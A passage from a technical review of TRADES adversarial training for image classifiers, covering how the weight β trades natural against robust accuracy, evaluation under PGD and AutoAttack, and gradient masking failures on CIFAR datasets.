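| Friendly version, ε = 16/255 in training | 84.39% | 57.12% |

At β = 6 and the usual budget, the friendly version gains 1.7 points of natural accuracy and loses 0.6 points of robust accuracy. The paper concludes that robustness need not compromise natural accuracy.

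Early-stopped attacks give less favourable results under AutoAttack, a stronger test than PGD. Pang and colleagues applied the same stopping rule to PGD training on a ResNet-18, with τ rising by one at two points during training. In the three schedules they tried, natural accuracy rose from 82.52% to between 85.67% and 86.56%, and PGD-10 accuracy fell by less than one point. But AutoAttack accuracy fell from 48.51% to between 45.96% and 46.60%, and most of this loss did not show up under PGD-10. The PGD-20 figures for the TRADES version are therefore not enough reason on their own to adopt it.

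## Choosing β: the balance between natural and robust accuracy

Theorem 3.1 holds for every λ, so it can't be used to choose β. That takes experiments, with a separate training run for each candidate value. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues tried ten values from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10. For each value, they trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with ε = 0.031 and tested it with PGD-20.

### The original sweep

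Six of the ten values are enough to show the pattern. The last two columns compare each row with the one above it.

| β | Natural accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy | Robust points gained per natural point lost | Natural errors added per boundary error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | – | – |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 4.2 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 2.0 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 1.0 | 0.49 |
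| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 0.3 | 0.75 |

Between β = 0.1 and β = 1, robust accuracy rises by 18.15 percentage points and natural accuracy falls by 4.30. More than half of the robust gain comes between 0.1 and 0.2. Between β = 1 and β = 5, robust accuracy rises by only 5.96 points while natural accuracy falls by 5.29, or about 1.1 robust points gained for each natural point lost. Above β = 3, robust accuracy rises by less than natural accuracy falls. From β = 4 to β = 5, the robust gain is 0.39 points, about as large as the spread that Zhang and colleagues report (±0.19 at β = 4 and ±0.33 at β = 5), while the natural loss of 1.18 points is well outside that spread.

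Diminishing returns are what one would expect from minimising a weighted sum. Write N for natural error and B for boundary error, and suppose that training could find the exact minimum of N + βB, first at a weight β₁ and then at a larger weight β₂. The first network must have the lower sum at β₁ and the second the lower sum at β₂. Rearranging these two conditions gives

$$\beta_1\ \le\ \frac{N_2-N_1}{B_1-B_2}\ \le\ \beta_2$$

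The fraction is the number of natural errors added for each boundary error removed. It can only rise as β rises, because a small β already removes the boundary errors whose removal adds few natural errors.

The last column of the table gives the measured ratio of natural error added to boundary error removed. It rises with β, as expected, but is much lower than β. Between β = 1 and β = 2 it should lie between 1 and 2, but it is 0.34, because TRADES puts the weight on a KL divergence instead of a count of errors, and the divergence can be small even when the prediction changes. This also explains why values of β above 1 are useful. If β multiplied the boundary error itself, robust accuracy would peak at β = 1, where the objective would be N + B, the robust error. With the KL penalty, robust accuracy peaks where the ratio reaches 1, and in this sweep the ratio was still 0.75 at β = 5.

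On MNIST, raising β barely reduces natural accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested the same ten values of β on a small convolutional network at ε = 0.1. From β = 0.1 to β = 5, robust accuracy rose from 91.09% to 95.65%, while natural accuracy fell only from 99.41% to 99.16%, a gain of about 18 robust points for each natural point lost. They suggest that this is because MNIST is an easier task. The gains still shrink as β grows, and the results at β = 4 and β = 5 are identical to two decimal places.

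### How often the attacker strikes

Suppose an attacker alters a share q of the inputs and always finds a harmful perturbation if one exists. The network's error is N on the unaltered inputs and N + B on the altered ones, so its overall error is

$$(1-q)\,N+q\,(N+B)=N+qB$$

The share q therefore weights the boundary error, and the last column of the table also gives the break-even share for each increase in β. Raising β from 1 to 2 lowers the overall error if the attacker alters more than 34% of the inputs, but raising it from 4 to 5 does so only if the attacker alters more than 75%.

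For the larger WRN-34-10, Zhang and colleagues report results at two settings. Raising β from 1 to 6 lowered natural accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92%, a loss of 3.72 points, and raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 49.14% to 56.61%, a gain of 7.47 points. If a fraction q of inputs is attacked, β = 6 gives higher overall accuracy when 7.47q > 3.72(1 − q), which means q must exceed 3.72/11.19, or about one third.

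| Share of inputs attacked | Overall accuracy, β = 1 | Overall accuracy, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 84.9% |
| 10% | 84.7% | 82.1% |
| 33% | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| 50% | 68.9% | 70.8% |
| 100% | 49.1% | 56.6% |

Few systems face attacks on a third of their inputs, so this calculation alone would usually favour a low β. But it treats all errors as equally serious. If an error under attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary one, the threshold falls from 33% to 4.7%. The calculation also assumes a worst-case attacker, who knows the network's weights and never misses a harmful perturbation. The threshold is higher for a weaker attacker.

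Network size also affects the choice. On ResNet-18, raising β from 1 to 5 is worthwhile only when q is above 47%, while on WRN-34-10, raising it from 1 to 6 is worthwhile when q is above 33%. The larger network seems to lose less natural accuracy for the same gain in robust accuracy, although this is based on a single pair of WRN-34-10 results.

A weak attack can reverse the ranking. In the same experiments, an attack by Carlini and Wagner barely lowered accuracy, leaving 84.03% at β = 1 and 81.24% at β = 6. When most perturbations fail, robust accuracy mainly reflects natural accuracy, so the less robust network scores higher. PGD-20 is strong enough to avoid this reversal, but it still overstates robustness. Zhang and colleagues report 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack for the β = 6 network, 3.5 points below its PGD-20 score. The one-third threshold would stay the same if the β = 1 network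 also lost 3.5 points, and would be lower if it lost more.

### Under AutoAttack and on other datasets

PGD can overstate robustness most at low β, so a stronger attack is needed to measure how robust accuracy changes with β. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 three times at each of three β values.

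| β | Natural accuracy | PGD-10 accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.7% | 28.8% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 58.6% | 28.5% | 22.9% |
| 6 | 55.7% | 29.4% | 24.4% |

Under PGD-10, β appears to have almost no effect on robust accuracy, so anyone tuning with that attack would choose β = 1 and get a network with almost no robustness. Under AutoAttack, the curve has the same shape as on CIFAR-10, steep at first and then nearly flat. Raising β from 3 to 6 adds 0.5 points of robust accuracy for each point of natural accuracy lost, and the break-even share is 65%. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 3 to 5 gives about the same ratio, with a break-even share of 68%.

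The left end of the curve is less certain. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) also reports a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with TRADES at β = 1. Its natural accuracy of 60.18% and PGD-20 accuracy of 28.93% are close to those of Li and colleagues, but its AutoAttack accuracy of 23.22% is not. Wang, Mo and colleagues used seven times as much weight decay, which may explain the difference, though other settings also differed. If their AutoAttack figure is typical of a successful run, the CIFAR-100 curve is almost flat from β = 1 onwards, and a high β mainly reduces the risk of a failed run.

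Two studies of related losses, using CIFAR-10 networks or AutoAttack, found similar curves. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) varied the weight of its own regulariser between 1 and 5 on WRN-34-10. When the regulariser was combined with TRADES, increasing its weight raised AutoAttack accuracy at first but lowered it slightly at 5, while natural accuracy fell moderately. *Survival of the Fittest Perturbations* (2024), whose loss keeps the two-part structure of TRADES, found that raising β increased AutoAttack accuracy and reduced natural accuracy.

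The loss of natural accuracy at a given β varies widely between datasets. Mouton and colleagues used β = 5 on five sets of medical images, and natural accuracy fell by between 2% and 12%. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, balanced accuracy (the average over the classes) fell from 88.55% to 76.08%. But when they blurred the test images, added noise or changed them in other ordinary ways, the TRADES network scored 45.78% and the ordinary network 24.89%. Where scanners or image quality vary, a robust network may therefore be worthwhile even if nobody attacks it, and the attack-share calculation understates its value.

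How TRADES compares with PGD training also depends on the dataset, and a β that lowers natural accuracy relative to PGD training on one dataset can raise it on another. In *Robust Alignment* (2026), switching a WRN-28-10 from PGD training to TRADES on CIFAR-10 lowered natural accuracy by 2.1 points and raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.9 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the same switch raised natural accuracy by 3.4 points and left AutoAttack accuracy unchanged at 20.0%.

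### Why most papers use 5 or 6

Zhang and colleagues recommend β values between 1 and 10 and used 1 and 6 in their main experiments, although their sweep stops at 5. Later papers mostly follow this precedent. *SORA* uses 6, citing the original recommendation for CIFAR-10. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 6 for TRADES on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 5 for MART, a later variant. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) uses 6 for both methods, "following their original papers", while *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses 5 for both and describes this as consistent with the original implementations.

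The difference between 5 and 6 hardly matters, since the curve is nearly flat there. Using these customary values makes results easier to compare, and a high β gives some protection against misleading PGD scores. But the right balance depends on the application, and 5 or 6 is probably too high for a user who expects few attacks.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a large benchmark, fixes β at 1 instead. It argues that PGD training has no such parameter, so tuning β would give TRADES an unfair advantage, and that other fields usually give KL terms a weight of 1. The first argument is reasonable, but fixing β at 1 also affects the comparison, because it tests TRADES near the less robust end of its usual range. The second argument is weaker, because in variational autoencoders, the example it cites, the weight of 1 follows from a bound on the likelihood of the data. The TRADES theorem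 leaves λ free, so it gives no similar reason to choose 1.

The recommended range also assumes one prediction per image. *Robustness Evaluation and Adversarial Training of an Instance Segmentation Model* (2022) applied TRADES to lane detection, where the network outputs a grid of 320 × 180 probabilities and the KL term sums 57,600 contributions. To keep the same balance, the paper divided the range of 1 to 10 by 57,600, giving 1.74×10⁻⁵ to 17.4×10⁻⁵. Tuning led to a β of 2.0×10⁻⁵, equivalent to about 1.2 in a classifier.

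For a new task, it makes sense to settle the other training settings before choosing β, because the higher weight decay that Pang and colleagues tested raised robust accuracy more than any increase in β above 3 did in the original sweep. Three runs at β = 1, 3 and 6 then show most of the trade-off curve. Testing these models with AutoAttack on held-out training images gives the break-even share of attacks for each increase in β, which one can compare with the expected share of attacks and the harm they would do.

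### Changing the weight during training or between images

β normally stays constant throughout a run, but some methods schedule the balance explicitly. The one that Wang and colleagues propose, Generalist, trains two copies of a network side by side, one on natural images with cross-entropy and one on perturbed images. A third set of weights, θ<sub>g</sub>, follows a mixture of the two:

$$\theta_g \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_g+0.001\,\big(\gamma\,\theta_{\text{rob}}+(1-\gamma)\,\theta_{\text{nat}}\big)$$

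In the later part of training, both copies restart from θ<sub>g</sub> at regular intervals, which keeps them close enough to average. The mixing ratio γ sets the balance between natural and robust accuracy, as β does in TRADES, and it can change during training. In a version with three copies, the best schedule kept γ at 1 for most of training and then lowered it to 0, so the robust copy dominates early and the others have more influence at the end.

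| | TRADES, β = 1: natural, AutoAttack | Generalist: natural, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.88%, 40.32% | 89.09%, 46.07% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-32-10 | 87.20%, 49.81% | 91.03%, 52.91% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.18%, 23.22% | 62.97%, 23.96% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-32-10 | 61.47%, 21.63% | 66.66%, 26.86% |

Generalist does better on both measures in every row, but part of its lead may come from its built-in weight averaging, which on its own improved the PGD-trained networks of Gowal and colleagues. The comparison also covers only β = 1. The TRADES ResNet-18 of Dong and colleagues reached 81.34% natural accuracy and 48.86% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, so it was more robust than the Generalist network but had much lower natural accuracy. On these figures, the TRADES network would be the better choice only if the attacker altered at least about three quarters of the inputs.

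Other methods give each image its own weight. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) multiplies each image's KL term by a weight that depends on the image, its perturbed copy and its label. It keeps all weights at 1 for the first epochs, because the network hasn't yet learned enough for its outputs to indicate which images are vulnerable.

An AI agent running Qwen 3.6 Plus arrived at a similar idea in *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI systems on machine learning research. Its loss adds a cross-entropy on the perturbed image to TRADES, and multiplies both this term and the KL term by w = 1 − p<sub>adv</sub>, where p<sub>adv</sub> is the probability of the true class under attack. The agent kept β = 6, so an image with p<sub>adv</sub> = 0.9 has an effective β of 0.6, and one with p<sub>adv</sub> = 0.1 has 5.4.

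Such weights also change the overall balance. If β is 6 and w averages 0.5 over the training set, the average β is 3. A weighted loss can then gain natural accuracy simply because its penalty is smaller, so a fair test would compare it with plain TRADES at several values of β, including the weighted loss's average.

### Setting the balance after training

A TRADES network has a fixed balance, and changing it means training again. *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (2020) avoids this with a conditional network, which takes the loss weight as an extra input. *Sparse Mixture Once-for-all Adversarial Training for Efficient In-Situ Trade-Off* (2023) explains that this input controls a scale and a shift applied to each channel after batch normalisation. A single trained network then covers a range of balances, and the operator can increase robustness when an attack seems likely. The later paper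 points out that these conditional networks need extra computation and storage, and often respond more slowly.

Two separately trained networks already give an operator crude control over the balance between natural and robust accuracy. If the operator tosses a coin for each input to choose between the β = 1 and β = 6 versions of WRN-34-10, the expected natural accuracy is 86.8%. The expected accuracy under attack is at least 52.9%, as long as the attacker can't predict the toss. A more elaborate method should do better.

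Mixing the outputs of two networks can do better. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, combine the probabilities g(x) of an ordinary network with the probabilities h(x) of a robust one:

$$(1-\alpha)\,g(x)+\alpha\,h(x)$$

The operator can change α at any time. Suppose an attacker fools the ordinary network into giving a wrong class a probability of 1. The mixture is still right if the robust network's probability for the true class exceeds its probability for that wrong class by more than (1 − α)/α. The required lead is 0.25 at α = 0.8 and rises to 1 at α = 0.5. The robust network's lead can never exceed 1, so *MixedNUTS* (2024), a version that requires no further training, limits α to values from 1/2 to 1.

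The same threshold determines the gain on natural images. If the ordinary network gives the true class a probability of 1 and the robust one ranks a wrong class first, the mixture corrects the error when the wrong class leads the true one by less than 0.25. So mixing works well if the robust network has large leads when it is right under attack and small ones when it is wrong on natural images. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) attributes the improvement mainly to this difference in confidence. A robust network whose confidence is never very high, as can be the case with TRADES at a high β, needs an α closer to 1, which reduces the ordinary network's influence.

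The adaptive smoothing paper also adds a third network, adapted from a detector of adversarial inputs, which adjusts the mixture for each image. When the robust network's prediction is provably stable, Bai and colleagues derive a radius within which no perturbation can make the mixture misclassify the image. But every prediction requires running at least two networks. A fair robustness test must also attack the whole mixture, since perturbations designed for one network may be far from the worst case for the mixture.

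### Single-number scores

Researchers often combine the two accuracies into one score so that they can rank methods. The simplest is the mean, which equals the overall accuracy when the attacker alters half of the inputs. Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, prefer the harmonic mean,

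$$H=\frac{2\,A_{\text{nat}}\,A_{\text{rob}}}{A_{\text{nat}}+A_{\text{rob}}}$$

where A<sub>nat</sub> and A<sub>rob</sub> are the natural and robust accuracies. They argue that it penalises models that give up robustness to inflate natural accuracy. It does, but by an amount that depends on the dataset. Differentiating H shows that one robust point counts as much as (A<sub>nat</sub>/A<sub>rob</sub>)² natural points. For the WRN-34-10 at β = 6 this is 2.25, the same preference as a user who expects attacks on 69% of inputs. For the CIFAR-100 network of Li and colleagues at β = 6 it is 5.2, which corresponds to 84%.

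The choice of score therefore affects the choice of β. In the original CIFAR-10 sweep, the mean is highest at β = 3, the harmonic mean at β = 4 and robust accuracy at β = 5. The choice of score can also reverse the ranking of two methods. *Robust Alignment* lists KD+SWA with 84.06% natural and 49.82% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, and ReBAT with 82.09% and 50.72%. KD+SWA has the higher mean (66.94 against 66.41), but ReBAT has the higher harmonic mean (62.70 against 62.56).

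Many published differences are no larger than this. Takahashi and colleagues' best method has a harmonic mean of 64.16 under AutoAttack, compared with 63.96 for the strongest version of their baseline. A lead of 0.2 from single runs is weak evidence, given how much robust accuracy varied between Gowal and colleagues' repeated runs.

Any error in an attack's estimate of robust accuracy also carries over to the combined score. In the CIFAR-100 sweep of Li and colleagues, the harmonic mean based on PGD-10 is 39.5 at β = 1 and 38.5 at β = 6, so β = 1 looks slightly better. With AutoAttack, the harmonic mean is 8.9 at β = 1 and 33.9 at β = 6, so β = 6 is much better.

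## Testing a trained model and spotting false robustness

A tester needs to be able to tell a large overestimate of robust accuracy from a small one. PGD-10 overstated robust accuracy by at least 24 points for the β = 1 networks that Li and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100. The error is usually much smaller. Outsiders attacked the CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and colleagues released in 2019 for two years and lowered its original robust accuracy figure by less than four points.

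### The 2018 competition

TRADES had its first outside test in a contest held before the TRADES paper appeared. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Mohanty and Bethge, 2018) describes the contest's three tracks, which were for robust models, targeted attacks and untargeted attacks. Attackers could send a model a limited number of images and see only the class it predicted, not probabilities or gradients. The images came from Tiny ImageNet. *Guessing Smart* (2018), an account by a competing team, adds that each evaluation run used 200 images and allowed 1,000 queries per image. The organisers kept testing the attacks against the five best models at the time, and the models against the five best attacks. More than 60 teams took part.

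The NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge based each model's score on the Euclidean length of the smallest perturbation that made it give a wrong label, with no fixed ε. Higher scores were better. The TRADES entry, built on ResNets, came first out of 1,995 submissions, with a mean distance 11.41% greater than the runner-up's. Perturbations computed on a TRADES network also won the targeted attack track.

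This is good evidence that TRADES works, because the attackers were trying to win and never saw the model's gradients, so misleading gradients would have given little protection. But an attack limited to 1,000 queries that return only a label is weak compared with one that has full access to the weights. Other advantages may also have contributed to the entry's result, such as augmentation that enlarged the dataset to 550,000 images, so the 11.41% doesn't measure the effect of the loss alone.

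### The original comparisons

Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the network. The table shows their main CIFAR-10 results at ε = 0.031. The first row covers four defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already broken with purpose-built attacks.

| Defence | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four defences with misleading gradients | – | 0% to 9% | Specially designed |
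| Penalty on the gradient of the loss | 95.34% | 0% | PGD-20 |
| Training with provable bounds | 27.07% | 23.54% | PGD-20 |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.30% | 47.04% | PGD-20 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% | PGD-20 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% | PGD-20 |

At β = 1, TRADES beats PGD training on both measures, and at β = 6 it gives up 2.4 points of natural accuracy for 9.6 points of robust accuracy. Using AutoAttack, Croce and Hein measured robust accuracy of 44.04% for PGD training and 53.08% for TRADES. That lead of 9.0 points is similar, so a weak test doesn't explain the gap. Early stopping explains much more of it, since Rice and colleagues stopped PGD training early and their network reached 53.42% in the same test, although it was twice as wide.

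Zhang and colleagues also tried transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes a perturbation on one network and applies it to another. For the CIFAR-10 transfer attacks, they used the β = 1 network.

| Source of the perturbation | PGD-trained network | TRADES, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.49% | 88.64% |
| Ordinarily trained network | 84.39% | 87.60% |
| The other robust network | 66.00% | 70.14% |

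"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" presents these results as further evidence that TRADES is more robust. But perturbations from the ordinary network lower each defence's accuracy by only about one point, so TRADES's 3.2-point lead in the second row comes almost entirely from its higher natural accuracy. In the third row, the PGD-trained network loses 19.5 points and TRADES loses 18.5. The comparison is more useful as a check on the gradients. An attacker who can use the network's own gradients should do more damage than one who can't, and PGD-20 did, reducing the TRADES network's accuracy to 49.14%.

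### The released networks under stronger attacks

Zhang and colleagues published the weights of their β = 6 networks for CIFAR-10 and MNIST and invited others to attack them. The table combines their leaderboard with Croce and Hein's tests of the same CIFAR-10 weights.

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single step | 61.06% |
| PGD-20 on the cross-entropy | 56.61% |
| The same with 1,000 steps | 56.43% |
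| PGD with 100 steps and five restarts | 55.24% |
| APGD on the cross-entropy, five restarts | 55.08% |
| APGD on the DLR loss, five restarts | 54.04% |
| APGD on the DLR loss, nine target classes | 53.10% |
| AutoAttack | 53.08% |
| EWR-PGD, December 2020 | 52.92% |

Running PGD for fifty times as many steps lowered accuracy by only 0.18 points. Restarts and better step sizes lowered it by another 1.35 points. Changing the attack's objective caused the largest drop, almost two points.

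The cross-entropy rises whenever the true class loses probability, even if no other class is close to overtaking it. Suppose one perturbation gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and three other classes 0.20 each, while another gives the true class 0.45 and the others 0.46, 0.05 and 0.04. Only the second changes the prediction, but PGD moves toward the first because its cross-entropy is higher, 0.92 against 0.80.

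The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) looks at the lead of the true class instead. Croce and Hein define it as

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where z<sub>(1)</sub> and z<sub>(3)</sub> are the largest and third-largest scores. It is negative while the prediction is right and positive once another class overtakes the true one. The targeted version replaces the strongest wrong class with a chosen one, and on CIFAR-10 nine targets cover every wrong class. This helps because the wrong class that starts closest isn't always the one that a perturbation can reach. Other successful attacks on the leaderboard point the same way. FAB had already reached 53.44% in June 2019, and an attack called MultiTargeted reached 53.07% that October.

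Since AutoAttack, the best entry has lowered the figure by another 0.16 points (16 images out of 10,000), to 52.92%. Several groups using different methods have obtained results within a few tenths of a point of each other, though this doesn't prove that 52.92% is the true robust accuracy.

On MNIST, the original test was further off in relative terms, as later attacks almost doubled the robust error, from 3.93% to 7.54%. Accuracy fell from 96.07% under 40-step PGD to 95.60% with 1,000 steps, 93.33% under FAB, 92.58% under Square Attack and 92.46% under ITA, the best entry, in August 2021. Square Attack uses no gradients, yet it was the strongest of AutoAttack's four parts on this network. Croce and Hein found that it lowered accuracy below the published result for all nine MNIST networks they tested. A plausible reason is that MNIST images are nearly black and white, so a network can learn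 to ignore pixel changes below some threshold, where the gradient is then close to zero.

The stronger test also revealed a gap between two methods that had looked equal on MNIST. Under 40-step PGD, Zhang and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 96.01% for PGD training and 96.07% for TRADES. Under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein measured 88.50% for the PGD-trained network that Mądry and colleagues released and 92.83% for TRADES. The two papers tested different PGD-trained networks, so part of this difference may come from the training run.

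### AutoAttack as the standard test

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard built around AutoAttack that covers more than 120 models. For each defence, it lists the AutoAttack result and the best known accuracy, which can be lower if someone has found a more effective attack (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022). *VanillaBench* (2026) still calls RobustBench the most widely used benchmark of its kind.

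Other attacks are stronger than AutoAttack on some networks. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* describes an attack that temporarily searches a larger region than the budget allows, and reports that it has higher success rates than AutoAttack on 105 robust models with less computation. In practice the difference can be negligible. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) applies both attacks to CIFAR-10 networks from three fast training methods, and the results agree to within a tenth of a point.

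A single average can also hide weak points. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* describes a test that creates some deliberately. The auditors choose 1% or 5% of the training images, all close to a decision boundary, and replace each label with the most likely wrong class. After training, they check whether a perturbation within the budget restores the original label. For TRADES, MART and PGD training, this worked much more often than an ordinary attack. With 1% of labels changed, the success rates for PGD training were 91.10% for restoring the original label and 36.82% for an ordinary attack. A high rate is unsurprising for mislabelled images near a boundary, and it doesn't make the reported robust accuracy wrong. But it is a reason to examine the most vulnerable images separately if some errors would be much more harmful than others.

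### Gradient masking

An attack that follows gradients fails if the gradients don't lead to harmful perturbations. Researchers call this gradient masking.

PGD can overestimate robustness when the gradient of the cross-entropy vanishes. Suppose the correct class scores 2 and the other two score 1 and 0. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes no prediction, so the network is as fragile as before. But the probabilities become 1, 0 and 0 to within the computer's precision, so the cross-entropy gradient p − y is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The DLR loss is −0.5 both before and after the scaling. For one CIFAR-10 network, Croce and Hein found that every version of PGD on the cross-entropy left 78.94% accuracy, while AutoAttack left 40.22%. Dividing the network's scores by a constant made the PGD estimate much more accurate.

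The loss surface can also be jagged. The gradient then exists but describes the loss only very close to the image, so it is a poor guide for a step of normal size. PGD with very large steps can beat PGD with small steps on such a network because it works partly like a random search. On one masked network, PGD reduced accuracy to 57.31% with steps of 2ε but only to 66.79% with steps of ε/4. On the released TRADES network, the small steps were more effective, as usual, leaving 55.24% accuracy compared with 56.24% for the large steps.

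A wide gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy suggests gradient masking but doesn't prove it. In *ExGrad*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a network that had 59.2% accuracy under PGD-20 and 50.0% under AutoAttack. APGD, a gradient-based attack, also reduced accuracy to 50.0% when it used the targeted DLR loss, so the gradients were informative and cross-entropy was the wrong loss for the attack to maximise. In the same experiments, TRADES showed no sign of masking.

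| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-4 | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 53.41% | 49.12% | 4.3 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 50.23% | 47.51% | 2.7 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 52.33% | 49.53% | 2.8 |
| TRADES, β = 9 | 53.12% | 49.88% | 3.2 |

### When TRADES itself masks gradients

Li and colleagues found that TRADES training sometimes produces a masked network by chance. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 at β = 3 with batches of 256 images and changed only the seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights.

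| | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seed | 24.4% | 20.3% | 4.1 |
| Another seed | 28.7% | 10.4% | 18.3 |

The second network scores higher under PGD-10 but is only about half as robust as the first, so selecting by PGD score would pick the wrong network. The same mistake can happen within a single training run, because early stopping usually keeps the epoch with the best PGD accuracy, and the gradients may be masked at that epoch.

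To count failures over many runs, Li and colleagues classed a run as failed if its PGD-10 accuracy was at least 8 points higher than its accuracy under Square Attack. Square Attack is normally the weaker of the two on CIFAR images. On the released CIFAR-10 network, it left 59.43% accuracy, 2.8 points more than PGD-20. A gap of 8 points in the opposite direction is hard to explain without masking, so false alarms should be rare.

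However, the rule can miss networks with overstated robustness. One CIFAR-10 network in the study by Croce and Hein had 59.09% accuracy under APGD on the cross-entropy and 64.22% under Square Attack, so it would pass easily, but it had only 29.35% under AutoAttack. The failure counts are therefore better for comparing settings than for estimating how many networks have overstated robustness.

Failures were more common with a low β, small batches and a high learning rate, and more common on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. They were rare at β = 6. Most of these runs kept the learning rate constant, which is unusual for TRADES. When Li and colleagues lowered the rate during training, as is standard, they got the following counts on CIFAR-100.

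| β | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 3 |
| 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 6 | 0 of 3 |

The three failed runs at β = 1 are the ones that averaged 4.8% under AutoAttack in the β sweep. A decaying learning rate seems to help at β = 3, where the constant rate had produced failures, but runs at β = 1 still failed with it. Three successful runs are weak evidence that a setting is safe. If half of all runs at a setting failed, three in a row would still succeed one time in eight.

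### Measuring whether the search has converged

Li and colleagues looked for the cause with the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which measures how much further the gradient suggests an attack could go. Let x′ be the perturbed image that the search returns and g the gradient of the loss there. Then

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x')=\max_{\|v-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\langle v-x',g\rangle=\epsilon\|g\|_1-\langle x'-x,g\rangle$$

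where ‖g‖<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. The value is zero if every pixel value with a nonzero gradient has already moved to the limit in the right direction.

Suppose an image has two pixel values, the attack budget is 8 levels and the gradient of the loss is (0.3, −0.1). If the attack has raised the first value by 8 and lowered the second by 8, the FOSC is 3.2 − 3.2 = 0. If it has raised both by 8, the FOSC is 3.2 − 1.6 = 1.6, which is the increase in loss that the gradient predicts from lowering the second value by 16 levels, from its upper limit to its lower limit.

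PGD would normally make that move within a few steps. If the FOSC is still high after ten steps, the gradient probably keeps changing direction as the image moves, as happens on a jagged loss surface. A low value doesn't rule out vanishing gradients. When gradients vanish completely, g is zero and so is the FOSC, even though the attack has found nothing. The FOSC therefore can't replace a test with Square Attack.

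### The proposed cause and the noise remedy

Li and colleagues conclude that the failures are a case of gradient masking, which researchers had already found in adversarial logit pairing. The TRADES loss makes this possible because its penalty depends in theory on the worst perturbation in the budget, but in practice on the one that a ten-step search finds. A network can lower the penalty by keeping its predictions stable or by making the loss surface so uneven that the search ends at a harmless perturbation, and the loss does not distinguish between the two.

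It is less clear why a low β makes this more likely. The cross-entropy may then dominate and push the network towards confident predictions, which are harder to keep stable throughout the perturbation budget. Having 100 classes may also contribute, because it puts more decision boundaries near each image. Neither explanation has direct experimental support. Adversarial weight perturbation did not prevent the failures, so flattening the loss with respect to the weights is apparently not enough to smooth it with respect to the pixels.

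Some runs recovered without any intervention, and the gap between the attacks closed again later in training. This means that masking isn't necessarily permanent, and it suggested a remedy:

1. Measure the FOSC during training.
2. If it exceeds a threshold, add Gaussian noise to the input images.
3. Return to ordinary TRADES training when the value is low again.

Adding noise to the training images is meant to disturb the network while its gradients are masked and make recovery more likely. The noise makes it harder to fit an uneven loss surface around particular images, because the images keep changing. Li and colleagues recommend this in addition to choosing safer settings or retraining a failed run. Measuring the FOSC takes an extra gradient at the final perturbed image, which adds two passes to the 25 that an efficient TRADES step needs, or 8%. But the trigger misses the same cases as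 the FOSC, so a run that uses the remedy still needs an independent test at the end.

### How far the finding applies

All these experiments used one architecture, ResNet-18, and mostly constant learning rates. Failures were rare at β = 6, which most papers use, so this finding gives little reason to distrust the many CIFAR-10 results at that setting, especially those that already include AutoAttack. The results of Ye and colleagues support this for a different network and a decaying learning rate. However, their lowest β was 3, and their TRADES results cover only CIFAR-10.

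The evidence at β = 1 conflicts, because the comparable network in *Generalist++* showed no such collapse under AutoAttack. A direct test would repeat both recipes over several seeds and change one setting at a time.

Dong and colleagues measured stable TRADES gradients with respect to the weights, whereas masking concerns the gradient with respect to the pixels, so their result doesn't contradict the finding. A network can train smoothly and still have a jagged loss surface around its images.

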